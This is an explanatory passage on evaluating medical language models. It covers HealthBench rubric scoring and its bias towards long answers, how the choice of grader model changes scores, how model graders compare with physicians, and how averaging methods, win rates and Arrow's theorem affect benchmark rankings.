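Each criterion has a number of points, which is negative if it describes something a reply should not do. A grading model reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets it. The score for one conversation is:

Score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a parent writes that their three-year-old has swallowed a button battery, which can burn through the gullet within hours. These invented criteria have 20 positive points:

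| Criterion | Points | Full reply | Full reply that also suggests waiting | "Go to the emergency department now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends them to an emergency department at once | +10 | Met | Met | Met |
| Says not to make the child vomit | +5 | Met | Met | – |
| Asks when it happened | +3 | Met | Met | – |
| Explains why batteries are dangerous | +2 | Met | Met | – |
| Says they can wait if the child seems well | −8 | – | Met | – |
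| Score | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The one-line reply gives the parent the most important advice, but it scores lower than a contradictory reply that might persuade them to stay at home. A larger penalty would fix this example, but the physicians have to predict which mistakes a model might make, and the model loses no points for a dangerous suggestion they didn't predict.

A conversation's score can be negative, but the benchmark's overall average can't fall below 0. Two smaller tests are now common because they leave more room for improvement. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 of the more difficult conversations. HealthBench Professional has 525 new conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chatbot for clinicians. In about a third of these, the physicians were trying to make the chatbot fail.

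The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Korean company NAVER, includes scores on both. All the models in the table reason before answering, and GPT-5 mini grades the replies. MedXpertQA is the difficult exam dataset described earlier.

| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 51.5 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 62.3 |
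| GPT-5.6-sol | 36.1 | 66.5 | 59.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 49.3 | 71.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest exam score and the lowest score on HealthBench Hard, so the two tests measure different things. NAVER made KMed-31B by training Gemma 4 31B further, partly on simulated consultations with rubrics. After that training, the model's HealthBench Hard score more than doubled, while its exam score stayed the same.

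In the version that answers without reasoning first, scores rose most for noticing missing context (from 9.0 to 36.2) and completeness (from 21.4 to 45.8). Accuracy rose less, from 34.9 to 44.0, and communication quality fell slightly. The training seems to have mainly taught the model to ask for missing information and cover more points, which is useful but different from knowing more medicine.

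### Do rubrics reward long answers?

In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues object that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive, risk-averse answers. They consider this a valuable stress test for a chatbot that works on its own, but argue it doesn't capture the back-and-forth clinicians expect from an assistant.

The mix of criteria supports the point about exhaustive answers. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a free software version of the test, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy, while only 8% concern clear communication. Physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13, lower than the 0.16 reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, though the two figures may not cover the same conversations. The physicians probably scored lower because they wrote a few sentences and the rubrics rewarded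 much longer answers, not because they knew less medicine.

The NAVER team's training experiment provides stronger evidence. They trained a model for consultations in two ways, using the same kind of rubric. In one version, the grader scored each criterion separately and added up the points. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark. The team then tested both versions with and without a penalty for long answers:

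| Reward during training | Hard | Hard, adjusted for length | Professional | Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for each criterion | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| One overall mark | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

Adding up the points led to answers about twice as long. They scored higher on the standard HealthBench but lower once the team adjusted for length. The answers probably grew because an extra paragraph can always earn a few more points, whereas a grader who gives one overall mark eventually stops raising it for added material.

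The adjusted scores depend on the size of the penalty, which OpenAI designed for HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Hard, a score of 3.8 may reflect the penalty as much as the answers. The adjustment also changes the ranking of models on HealthBench Hard, so KMed-31B's lead in the earlier table depends partly on ignoring length. *InclusionMed* (2026), a newer suite that includes HealthBench Professional, reports the adjusted score. Publishing the adjusted and unadjusted scores with the average answer length would let readers judge the effect of length.

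The MedHELM team's criticism that HealthBench's conversations are single-turn is less fair, because many include several earlier messages. HealthBench also has a category for recognising when information is missing, so a model can earn points for asking a good question. But the conversation ends there, so HealthBench, unlike KlinikeBench, can't measure whether the model would use the answer well.

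Other teams object to the criteria themselves. *GAPS* (2025) points out that HealthBench doesn't explicitly justify why some criteria are worth more than others, or formally link them to medical evidence. GAPS generates its own rubrics from clinical guidelines, which makes them easier to check, but guidelines often don't cover patients with several illnesses. *ExecRubrics* (2026) warns that raters interpret vague criteria inconsistently. For example, "Explains the risks" could be read as requiring one sentence or ten.

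ClinConsensus scores each case on exactly 30 criteria and gives no credit to an answer that covers too few of them, so a poor answer can't earn partial credit. But a good answer to a simple question rarely needs to make 30 separate points, so the fixed number may encourage padding.

### The same model under different graders

HealthBench scores depend heavily on which model does the grading. OpenAI used GPT-4.1, but other teams often choose a newer or cheaper grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares scores for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, using its low reasoning setting:

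| Grader | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's published score) | 53.0 | 22.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.3 | 50.2 |

With Qwen3 as the grader, gpt-oss-120b scores almost as high on HealthBench Hard as KMed-31B does in the NAVER table. The MeditronFO team generated its own answers from gpt-oss-120b, so these differ from the ones OpenAI graded. But the scores from both of the team's graders are also higher than those OpenAI published for the model's high reasoning setting (57.6 and 30.0), so the graders probably account for most of the gap.

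If a new grader added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would stay the same. The results from Inspect Evals suggest a less regular change. It used GPT-4o mini as the grader, mostly on a sample of 250 conversations:

| Model | GPT-4.1 as grader | GPT-4o mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 39 |
| o1 | 42 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 47 |
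| o3 | 60 | 51 |

The two weakest models gained points and the others lost them, shrinking the gap between first and last place from 44 points to 29. A less reliable grader could cause this by crediting weak answers for criteria they don't meet and missing some that strong answers do meet. The sample explains some of the differences, since each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. Inspect Evals also had to use a later version of Gemini. The ranking didn't change here, but models with similar scores would be harder to separate.

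HealthBench includes a test that compares graders' decisions with physicians'. Inspect Evals tried three small models on this test and found no significant difference between them, so it kept GPT-4o mini. However, the test uses only the 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. In the MeditronFO results, Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on these shared criteria and more lenient on those written for a single conversation. A grader can therefore do well on the test and still inflate the main score.

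### The MedHELM jury

On MedHELM's 13 open-ended benchmarks, each of the three jurors rates an answer's accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5, and the benchmark averages the ratings. If the three criteria count equally, the average can hide a serious mistake, as it can with clinicians' ratings. A clear, thorough treatment plan with a dangerous dose might get 2 for accuracy and 5 for both completeness and clarity, for an average of 4. An accurate plan that leaves out some detail might also average 4, with 5 for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 4 for clarity.

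Bedi, Cui and colleagues also checked whether the results depend on which graders are on the jury. They report testing all seven possible three-member juries from their pool. The juries' scores had an average correlation above 0.85, and on 12 of the 13 datasets, every jury gave the same models the highest and lowest scores.

The seven groups tested were probably all the combinations of three graders, including single graders and pairs. Three-member juries alone would not give seven, since a pool of four graders gives four and a pool of five gives ten. Because the groups share members, their scores agree more than those of independent juries would. A tougher test would compare the original jury with three entirely different models.

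The jurors' average ratings for accuracy ranged from 3.91 to 4.36. On a scale from 0 to 1, that gap is about 0.11, as large as the gap between the best and worst models on MedHELM's note-writing tasks. The difference between jurors doesn't affect the ranking if a strict juror is equally strict with every model. But it makes a score of 0.80 hard to interpret by itself, and a later version of the suite can't change jurors without regrading the old answers.

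In the earlier comparison with clinicians, the jury's lead over BERTScore was too small to be reliable. The jury's agreement with clinicians was probably modest partly because each benchmark uses the same general criteria for every patient. The MedHELM team acknowledges that criteria for individual cases could work better.

### How Medmarks chose its graders

Warner and colleagues compared ten inexpensive models before choosing graders for the open-ended part of Medmarks. They had all ten grade the same answers, picked the questions where the graders disagreed most, and asked people to compare pairs of grades without knowing which model produced them. When two graders did about equally well, the team chose the cheaper one. Focusing on disagreements saves effort but misses mistakes that all ten graders make.

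GPT-5 mini was the best all-round grader. For most datasets, the team paired it with Gemini 3 Flash, or with Grok 4.1 Fast if the task required a numerical rating. Gemini was otherwise an excellent grader, but its numerical ratings were far too high. A grader that does well on yes-or-no questions may therefore not give useful marks out of five.

For open-ended exam questions in CareQA, the graders answer four yes-or-no questions. Does the answer make the same main claim as the reference? Does it include the necessary details? Does it add anything substantial that could change whether it is correct? Does it contain a critical error, such as a false statement or unsafe advice? Recording critical errors separately is better than using an average score out of five, because a benchmark can then report how often these errors occur.

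GPT-5 nano is the only grader for one dataset, because the people comparing grades strongly preferred it there. The paper's main text identifies this dataset as MedCaseReasoning, but part of the appendix identifies it as MedExQA, so anyone reproducing the scores would have to check the code.

### GRAND-ROUNDS

GRAND-ROUNDS is a dataset for comparing graders with physicians on several kinds of clinical task. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 physician scores from seven studies of diagnosis, treatment decisions and clinical notes. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, but only 11 physicians scored them.

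The team gave each grading model the original rubric and measured how often its score was close to the physicians'. For the first and last tasks below, this means within one point on a scale from 0 to 5. For the others, it means within 10% of the maximum score. PrecepTron is the team's own grader, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 32B. The figures are percentages:

| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 32B | PrecepTron | Two physicians |
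|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 87 | 74 | 83 | 82 | 92 | 92 |
| Explaining a diagnosis | 30 | 28 | 68 | 46 | 61 | 67 |
| Choosing treatment | 71 | 84 | 80 | 72 | 80 | 95 |
| Writing a consultation note | 75 | 82 | 78 | 76 | 81 | 77 |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 87 | 91 | 86 | 87 | 91 | 88 |

Without fine-tuning, none of the models matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five tasks. GPT-5 and Claude did especially badly at grading explanations of a diagnosis, which are scored on a 19-point rubric. They gave average scores of 59% and 57%, while the physicians gave 74%. Claude was the strictest of the three commercial models on difficult published cases but the most generous of all on emergency patients, so a benchmark could not correct its scores by assuming it is always too strict.

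The last column is not a fair target because the team compared the models with the physicians' final or average score, but compared the physicians with each other. As in MedHELM, the models' test is easier. A model that scores 91% when two physicians agree 88% of the time is therefore not necessarily a better grader than a physician.

High agreement is also easier to reach when most answers get similar marks, so the team reports both agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On emergency patients, fine-tuning raised PrecepTron's agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered its kappa from 0.68 to 0.60, so it's unclear whether the grader improved.

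### What makes graders agree with physicians

Fine-tuning was the most reliable way to improve agreement. For each type of rubric, the team trained Qwen3 on physician-scored answers to between 2 and 46 cases. Agreement rose by 4 to 15 points on the five tasks. For explaining a diagnosis, training on 93 scored answers to just two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. The team repeated examples with less common scores during training so the model wouldn't learn to always give the usual score. Without this step, kappa for consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, though simple agreement hardly changed.

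Prompting worked less well. Putting five scored examples in the prompt helped on some tasks but lowered Qwen3's agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. An automatic method for improving the prompt lowered Qwen3's agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. Five examples may have been too few to show how a particular group of physicians applies a rubric.

The team also tried a jury that averaged the scores of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, but its agreement on explaining a diagnosis was 44%, compared with 68% for Gemini alone. Averaging helps when graders make independent errors in both directions, but here two of the three were much too strict. Testing each model before adding it to a jury is therefore safer than assuming that a jury will outperform a single grader.

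PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five of the original studies without new physician scores, which supports using it to test newer models on the same tasks. This isn't independent confirmation of the findings, because PrecepTron learned the original physicians' preferences from their scores. The treatment test used only three new cases and the test of explaining a diagnosis only four, so PrecepTron's performance on other kinds of patient is uncertain.

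Model graders have done better on summaries of patients' records. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Croxford and colleagues had language models rate summaries with a nine-part instrument that clinicians had already tested. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed most closely with human raters, with an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.82, and took about 22 seconds per summary. Having several models discuss their ratings was no better than using one good reasoning model.

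That ICC is well above the MedHELM jury's 0.47, but the two studies used different texts and rating scales, so the figures don't show that o3-mini is a better grader than the jury. The more detailed instrument may still have helped, because "organised" and "free of stigmatising language" require less interpretation than a general mark for clarity.

### Favouring a grader's own family

A model grader might give higher marks to text that resembles its own. On the open-ended part of Medmarks, GPT-5 mini graded most of the datasets, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 ranked first and second, which is a reason to check for this bias. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked eighth even though a Gemini model was often the second grader. The OpenAI models may have ranked higher because they wrote better answers.

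Buckley and colleagues tested this more directly. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each answered the same cases, then graded all three sets of answers. None consistently favoured its own. This is reassuring, but one of the four tasks had only six cases, and the team didn't test whether a small model favours a larger one from the same company, as GPT-5 mini might. Benchmark developers can reduce the risk by using graders from companies whose models they aren't testing, or by publishing each grader's scores separately.

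A grader's preference for long answers is harder to rule out. Longer answers may score higher because they contain more useful information, or because the grader gives credit for detail that isn't useful. Adding a harmless but irrelevant paragraph to some answers would help to separate these explanations, because a good grader shouldn't give those answers a higher score.

### When the grader knows better than the reference

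A grader with enough medical knowledge may also detect that the reference is wrong. Warner and colleagues found that some newer models did this, and described it as both a benefit and a problem. For example, the CareQA reference answer about an infected swelling omits antibiotics. If a model's answer included them, a strict comparison would count them as a mistake, but a grader that detected the omission would accept them.

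When a grader can use both a reference answer and its own medical knowledge, readers can't tell which standard it applied. If the grader and the tested model have learned the same error, perhaps because they were trained on the same websites, the grader may mark that error as correct even when the reference is right. Replacing the grader could then change which answers count as right. The CareQA instructions, for example, tell the grader to assume that the reference is correct but often incomplete, and to also use general medical knowledge when looking for critical errors.

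It would be better for the grader to flag suspected errors in the reference answers. A clinician could then correct each error once, and the correction would apply to every model.

### Physicians' scores can also mislead

Researchers usually judge graders by how well they agree with clinicians, but the clinicians' scores may be too generous or reward the wrong things. Buckley and colleagues found this when they gave GPT-5 at most the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of difficult published cases and used PrecepTron to grade its answers. GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten possibilities 42% of the time, but with only one guess it was right 12% of the time. Physicians who give full marks for any list that contains the right diagnosis are therefore measuring something quite different from the ability to make a diagnosis.

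Some of the high scores were wrong. One case began with a 70-year-old woman who had a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders, and PrecepTron gave it 5 out of 5. The actual diagnosis was an abnormal opening between the gullet and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. Buckley and colleagues call the score borderline and suggest that PrecepTron may have learned lenient scoring from the physicians.

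In another case, the patient had pernicious anaemia, which results from a lack of vitamin B12. GPT-5 suggested only an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression, yet its answer earned at least 80% of the available points. The rubric mostly rewards sound reasoning, including evidence for and against each possibility. This may be reasonable for assessing a student, but a hospital might assume that 80% means the diagnosis was right.

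Benchmark designers could also test graders the way researchers have tested ROUGE-L and BERTScore, with deliberate errors and harmless rewordings. Clinicians wouldn't have to agree on whether an answer deserves 3 or 4 out of 5, but they would still need to agree that each inserted error is harmful.

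## Combining unlike scores into one ranking

Exact match, F1, ROUGE-L and a jury's ratings all fit on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are easy to average, but they measure different things. The formula that combines them can determine which model ranks first.

### The formulas

Let s(i, d) be the score of model i on dataset d, in a suite with n datasets and m models. Wu and colleagues rank models on BRIDGE by the plain mean:

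Mean(i) = sum of s(i, d) over all datasets / n

Gu and colleagues thought a plain mean would give too much weight to finding names in abstracts, a simple task with many existing datasets. For BLURB, they average the scores within each task type, then average the results over the g types:

Grouped mean(i) = sum over task types of (mean of s(i, d) within the type) / g

MedHELM's main ranking uses the win rate, which depends only on which model scores higher on each dataset:

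Win rate(i) = sum over datasets of (number of models that i beats on d) / (n × (m − 1))

For Medmarks, Warner and colleagues count a tie as half a win and give larger datasets more weight. If w(i, d) is the model's win rate on one dataset and N(d) is the number of test items in it:

Weighted win rate(i) = sum of (log N(d) × w(i, d)) / sum of log N(d)

Weighting each dataset by the logarithm of its number of items stops the largest datasets from dominating. HEAD-QA, a set of Spanish exam questions, has 12,800 items and M-ARC has 100, but HEAD-QA gets only about twice the weight.

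Other researchers report a model's average rank. A model's rank on a dataset is one more than the number of models that beat it, so if there are no ties:

Average rank(i) = 1 + (m − 1) × (1 − win rate(i))

Average rank and win rate therefore always put the models in the same order, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow*. A win rate of 0.66 among MedHELM's nine models corresponds to an average rank of 3.7.

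Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the verifiable part of Medmarks with a win rate of 0.663. By the same formula, if it faced all 70 of the other model configurations, its average rank would be about 25th, which is oddly low for the overall winner in a field with many small models. This may be because Warner and colleagues compared models question by question instead of dataset by dataset. Two models often both answer a question correctly or both miss it, and counting those ties as half a win would pull every win rate towards 0.5.

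The last method is the mean relative improvement over a baseline model, whose score on each dataset is b(d):

Mean relative improvement(i) = sum of ((s(i, d) − b(d)) / b(d)) / n

### Averaging ROUGE-L with accuracy

Chen and colleagues average entity F1, macro-F1, accuracy and ROUGE-L over their 12 datasets. The best earlier fine-tuned models score 0.654 and GPT-4 without examples scores 0.456. Each task type has two datasets, so BLURB's method would give the same averages. The last column shows how much each type contributes to the gap:

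| Task type | Metric | Fine-tuned models | GPT-4 | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding entities | Entity F1 | 0.930 | 0.691 | 0.040 |
| Extracting relations | Macro-F1 | 0.763 | 0.311 | 0.075 |
| Classifying documents | Macro-F1 | 0.890 | 0.650 | 0.040 |
| Answering questions | Accuracy | 0.577 | 0.672 | −0.016 |
| Summarising | ROUGE-L | 0.320 | 0.182 | 0.023 |
| Simplifying | ROUGE-L | 0.442 | 0.231 | 0.035 |
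| All | | 0.654 | 0.456 | 0.197 |

The four ROUGE-L datasets account for 0.058 of the gap, or about 29%. But a point of ROUGE-L and a point of accuracy measure different things. On PubMedQA, one percentage point of accuracy means five more correct answers out of 500, while a point of ROUGE-L may reflect only a stock phrase.

A model can score close to 1 on accuracy, but the best fine-tuned models scored only 0.21 to 0.45 on the datasets scored with ROUGE-L. A model that matched those scores and scored 1 on the other eight datasets would average 0.79.

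GPT-4 scored 0.190 lower than BART on ROUGE-L for PubMed summaries, although the two models had similar ratings for accuracy. That one difference lowers GPT-4's average by 0.016, which cancels its entire advantage on medical questions.

Without ROUGE-L, the gap between the fine-tuned models and GPT-4 widens slightly to 0.209. On the other eight datasets, the fine-tuned models average 0.790 and GPT-4 averages 0.581. Mixing the metrics therefore doesn't explain the fine-tuned models' lead, but the size of the gap has no clear meaning.

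Researchers could rescale the scores on each dataset so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. But a model's score would then depend on which other models they tested, and if all the models performed similarly, a trivial difference would stretch to cover the whole scale.

### Hidden weights

A plain mean gives every dataset the same weight, so a type of task counts for more if researchers have built more datasets for it. BLURB's method corrects this but creates a different imbalance:

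| Part of BLURB | Weight in a plain mean | Weight in BLURB's score |
|---|---|---|
| Five datasets on finding names | 38% | 17% |
| One of those five | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| Two question-answering datasets | 15% | 17% |
| BIOSSES, sentence similarity | 7.7% | 17% |

BIOSSES is the only dataset of its type, so its 20 test pairs count as much toward the BLURB total as all five name-finding datasets together. Its metric is the correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's ratings. With 20 pairs, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.76 to 0.96. A correlation at the lower end would reduce the BLURB total by 2.3 points, more than the 0.9 points that separate PubMedBERT from BioBERT. Some of the error cancels out in a comparison because every model is tested on the same 20 pairs, but a gap that small is still not reliable.

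In MedHELM, clinical decision support makes up 32% of the average because it has 12 benchmarks, while administration has five and makes up 14%. English tasks make up 40% of a BRIDGE score and Norwegian tasks 3%. If a model that averaged 44 in every language scored zero in Norwegian instead, its total would fall by only 1.5 points, so a hospital in Oslo could easily miss the failure.

A dataset also gains hidden weight when several of its metrics enter the average. In *GRAM*, Wu and Pan (2026) tested ways of merging four medical models into fewer, and averaged the results over ten columns. Two exam datasets supplied one column each, while two sets of doctor–patient dialogues supplied four each, all BLEU or ROUGE scores. The dialogues therefore had 80% of the weight.

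Their relative-improvement score made this imbalance worse because it gives the most weight to columns where the baseline was close to zero. The GRAM method's mean improvement over the original model was 75.5%. On one set of dialogues, BLEU rose from 1.05 to 5.62 out of 100, an increase of 435%, which accounted for 43.5 of the 75.5 points. The two exam columns together contributed only 3.0 points, although accuracy rose from 51.9% to 58.5% on MedQA and from 74.8% to 87.6% on a Chinese exam.

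Average rank isn't affected by this, and it ordered the methods differently. Fisher-Merge, an older method, had the lowest relative improvement of the nine, at 27.2%, but a better average rank than three others. GRAM came first by both measures.

### GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* reports both an average and a win rate, and the two disagree about which of these models is better:

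| Model | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The scores for the 37 individual benchmarks explain the reversal. Claude scores higher on 19 and GPT-4o on 13, with five ties after rounding. But GPT-4o's two largest leads are 0.24 each, while Claude's largest is 0.16. A win rate counts every lead equally, so Claude benefits from winning more often. The mean also depends on the size of the leads, which favours GPT-4o.

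The averages are best read as a tie. Before rounding, GPT-4o leads Claude by about 0.002 (0.737 to 0.735), a smaller gap than the rounded averages show. One of GPT-4o's two largest leads is on EHRSQL, where models turn a question about patient records into a database query, and removing that benchmark would put Claude ahead by 0.004.

Claude's lead in wins isn't very secure either. On ten of the 32 benchmarks without a tie, the scores differ by 0.02 or less, which could be chance if the test set is small. On a test of 100 questions, a model gets the same win whether it answers one more question correctly than the other model or 30 more.

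The order of MedHELM's two leading models depends on how their scores are combined. DeepSeek R1 beats o3-mini on 19 benchmarks and loses on 14, but o3-mini has the higher average. More than half of the difference in averages comes from a single benchmark, on which DeepSeek scores 0.22 and o3-mini 0.64. Someone who needs a model for many separate jobs, and can use a different one where it fails, might prefer DeepSeek, while someone who wants to avoid very poor results might prefer o3-mini.

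### How other models change a win rate

DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini have the same win rate in MedHELM, but only because the rate also includes their results against seven other models. If MedHELM had tested just these two, DeepSeek R1 would have won by 57% to 43%, counting ties as half. Since their overall rates are equal, o3-mini must have beaten the other seven more often than DeepSeek R1 did.

Adding a model can also reverse the order of two others without changing any of their scores. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks. Here the models are called A, B and C, and D is added later:

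| Number of tasks | Order of three models, best first | Order after D is added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

With three models, A and B each win 10 of their 18 comparisons and C wins 7. Adding a fourth model, D, brings B to 19 wins out of 27 and A to 16. (The paper prints 17 for A, but the rankings give 16.) A, B and C stay in the same order on every task, but B moves ahead of A because it beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six.

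The developer of B could exploit this by submitting a slightly weaker version of the same model, which would lose to B on every task but still beat A on some. This can also happen unintentionally, because researchers often test several sizes or settings of one model. For example, Medmarks includes OpenAI's gpt-oss models at three levels of reasoning and several compressed versions of Qwen3 30B. A reader can reduce the problem by keeping one version of each model and recalculating the win rates.

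Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general exam benchmark. They ranked models within each subject by averaging their ranks on accuracy, response time and answer length. On world history, adding a version of Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. The Llama model was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude lost a place on speed. Such reversals may be less common in medical suites, which usually combine measures of quality that probably agree more than accuracy and speed do.

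### Diversity and stability

Comparing models two at a time would keep other models from affecting each result, but it may not produce a ranking. In the nine-task example, A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so whichever model is ranked first has lost to one of the others. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles of this kind in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 shows that this is a general problem with rankings. Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. If a benchmark uses only the order of the models on each task, no formula can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of results:

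- No single task always decides the final order.
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- The final order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.

Win rate and average rank fail the last condition. However, a cycle is impossible if the tasks' rankings follow certain patterns. In one such pattern, the models can be arranged along a line so that, for every task, models rank lower the further they are from that task's top model in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU and found that this pattern held across all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them (41%). Designers of a medical suite could run the same check before publishing a ranking.

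The plain mean avoids Arrow's result because it uses the scores themselves, so adding a model never changes the order of the others. But it depends on the scale of each task. Suppose model X scores 0.90 and 0.60 on two yes-or-no tasks, and model Y scores 0.70 and 0.75. X leads by 0.750 to 0.725. If half the answers in the first task's key were replaced with random ones, X's score on that task would fall to 0.70 on average, and Y's to 0.60. Y would then lead overall by 0.675 to 0.650, even though X would still be better on the first task and Y on the second.

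Zhang and Hardt measured how much such changes affect existing benchmarks. They first calculated how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

Diversity = 1 − 12S / (n² × (m³ − m))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total of ranks over all tasks and the average total. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. In the nine-task example, the totals are 17, 17 and 20, so S is 6 and diversity is 0.96. This high diversity helps explain why one extra model could change the result.

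They then looked for changes that would move the final ranking as far as possible without altering the order of the existing models on any task. They added random labels to the tasks in benchmarks that average scores, and added other models to benchmarks that use win rates. On HELM, the general suite on which MedHELM is based, they started with the top 20% of models and added the rest, which changed the order at the top.

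Among seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, those with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings. Repeating one task many times would give a perfectly stable ranking, but the repeats would add no information.

The study included no medical suites, and it measured the largest change the researchers could find, so ordinary changes will usually have less effect. The result still matters for medical benchmarks because their designers deliberately combine very different kinds of work. If one model is better at coding and another at writing letters, neither is clearly better overall, and a small change to the suite can reverse their order.

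Confidence intervals usually leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Without examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scores 44.2 on BRIDGE, with a 95% interval of 43.5 to 45.0. The intervals for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro overlap with it, so they don't establish which model is best. All three intervals would be wider if they accounted for the choice of tasks. If the scores on the 87 tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points, a new sample of similar tasks could easily move the average by 5 points either way. The gap between two models would move less, because a harder set of tasks lowers both scores.

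### What a profile shows a hospital

A profile lists a model's scores for each kind of work instead of combining them. These are the MedHELM results for the four models discussed above. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is more useful as an example than as buying advice:

| Model | Clinical decisions | Writing notes | Patient communication | Research | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
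| DeepSeek R1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

DeepSeek and o3-mini have the same win rate, but a hospital has reason to try DeepSeek first for answering patients' messages and o3-mini first for help with clinical decisions. The profile is best used to compare models within one column, because each column uses its own mix of metrics.

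Each figure in the profile is also an average, so it can hide the same problems as an overall score. GPT-4o leads Claude by about 0.06 on research, and 0.04 of that comes from EHRSQL, which tests writing database queries. GPT-4o scores 0.32 on this benchmark and Claude scores 0.08, so someone would need to check the queries from either model. On the other five research benchmarks, GPT-4o averages 0.80 and Claude averages 0.77.

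A hospital can also set a minimum score for each task it cares about, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a failure. This matters for assigning billing codes, which MedHELM scores with F1. None of the nine models scored above 0.35, and o3-mini, which had the highest overall average, scored 0.24. A win rate can't show this kind of failure, because a model can beat the others when all of them are too inaccurate to use.
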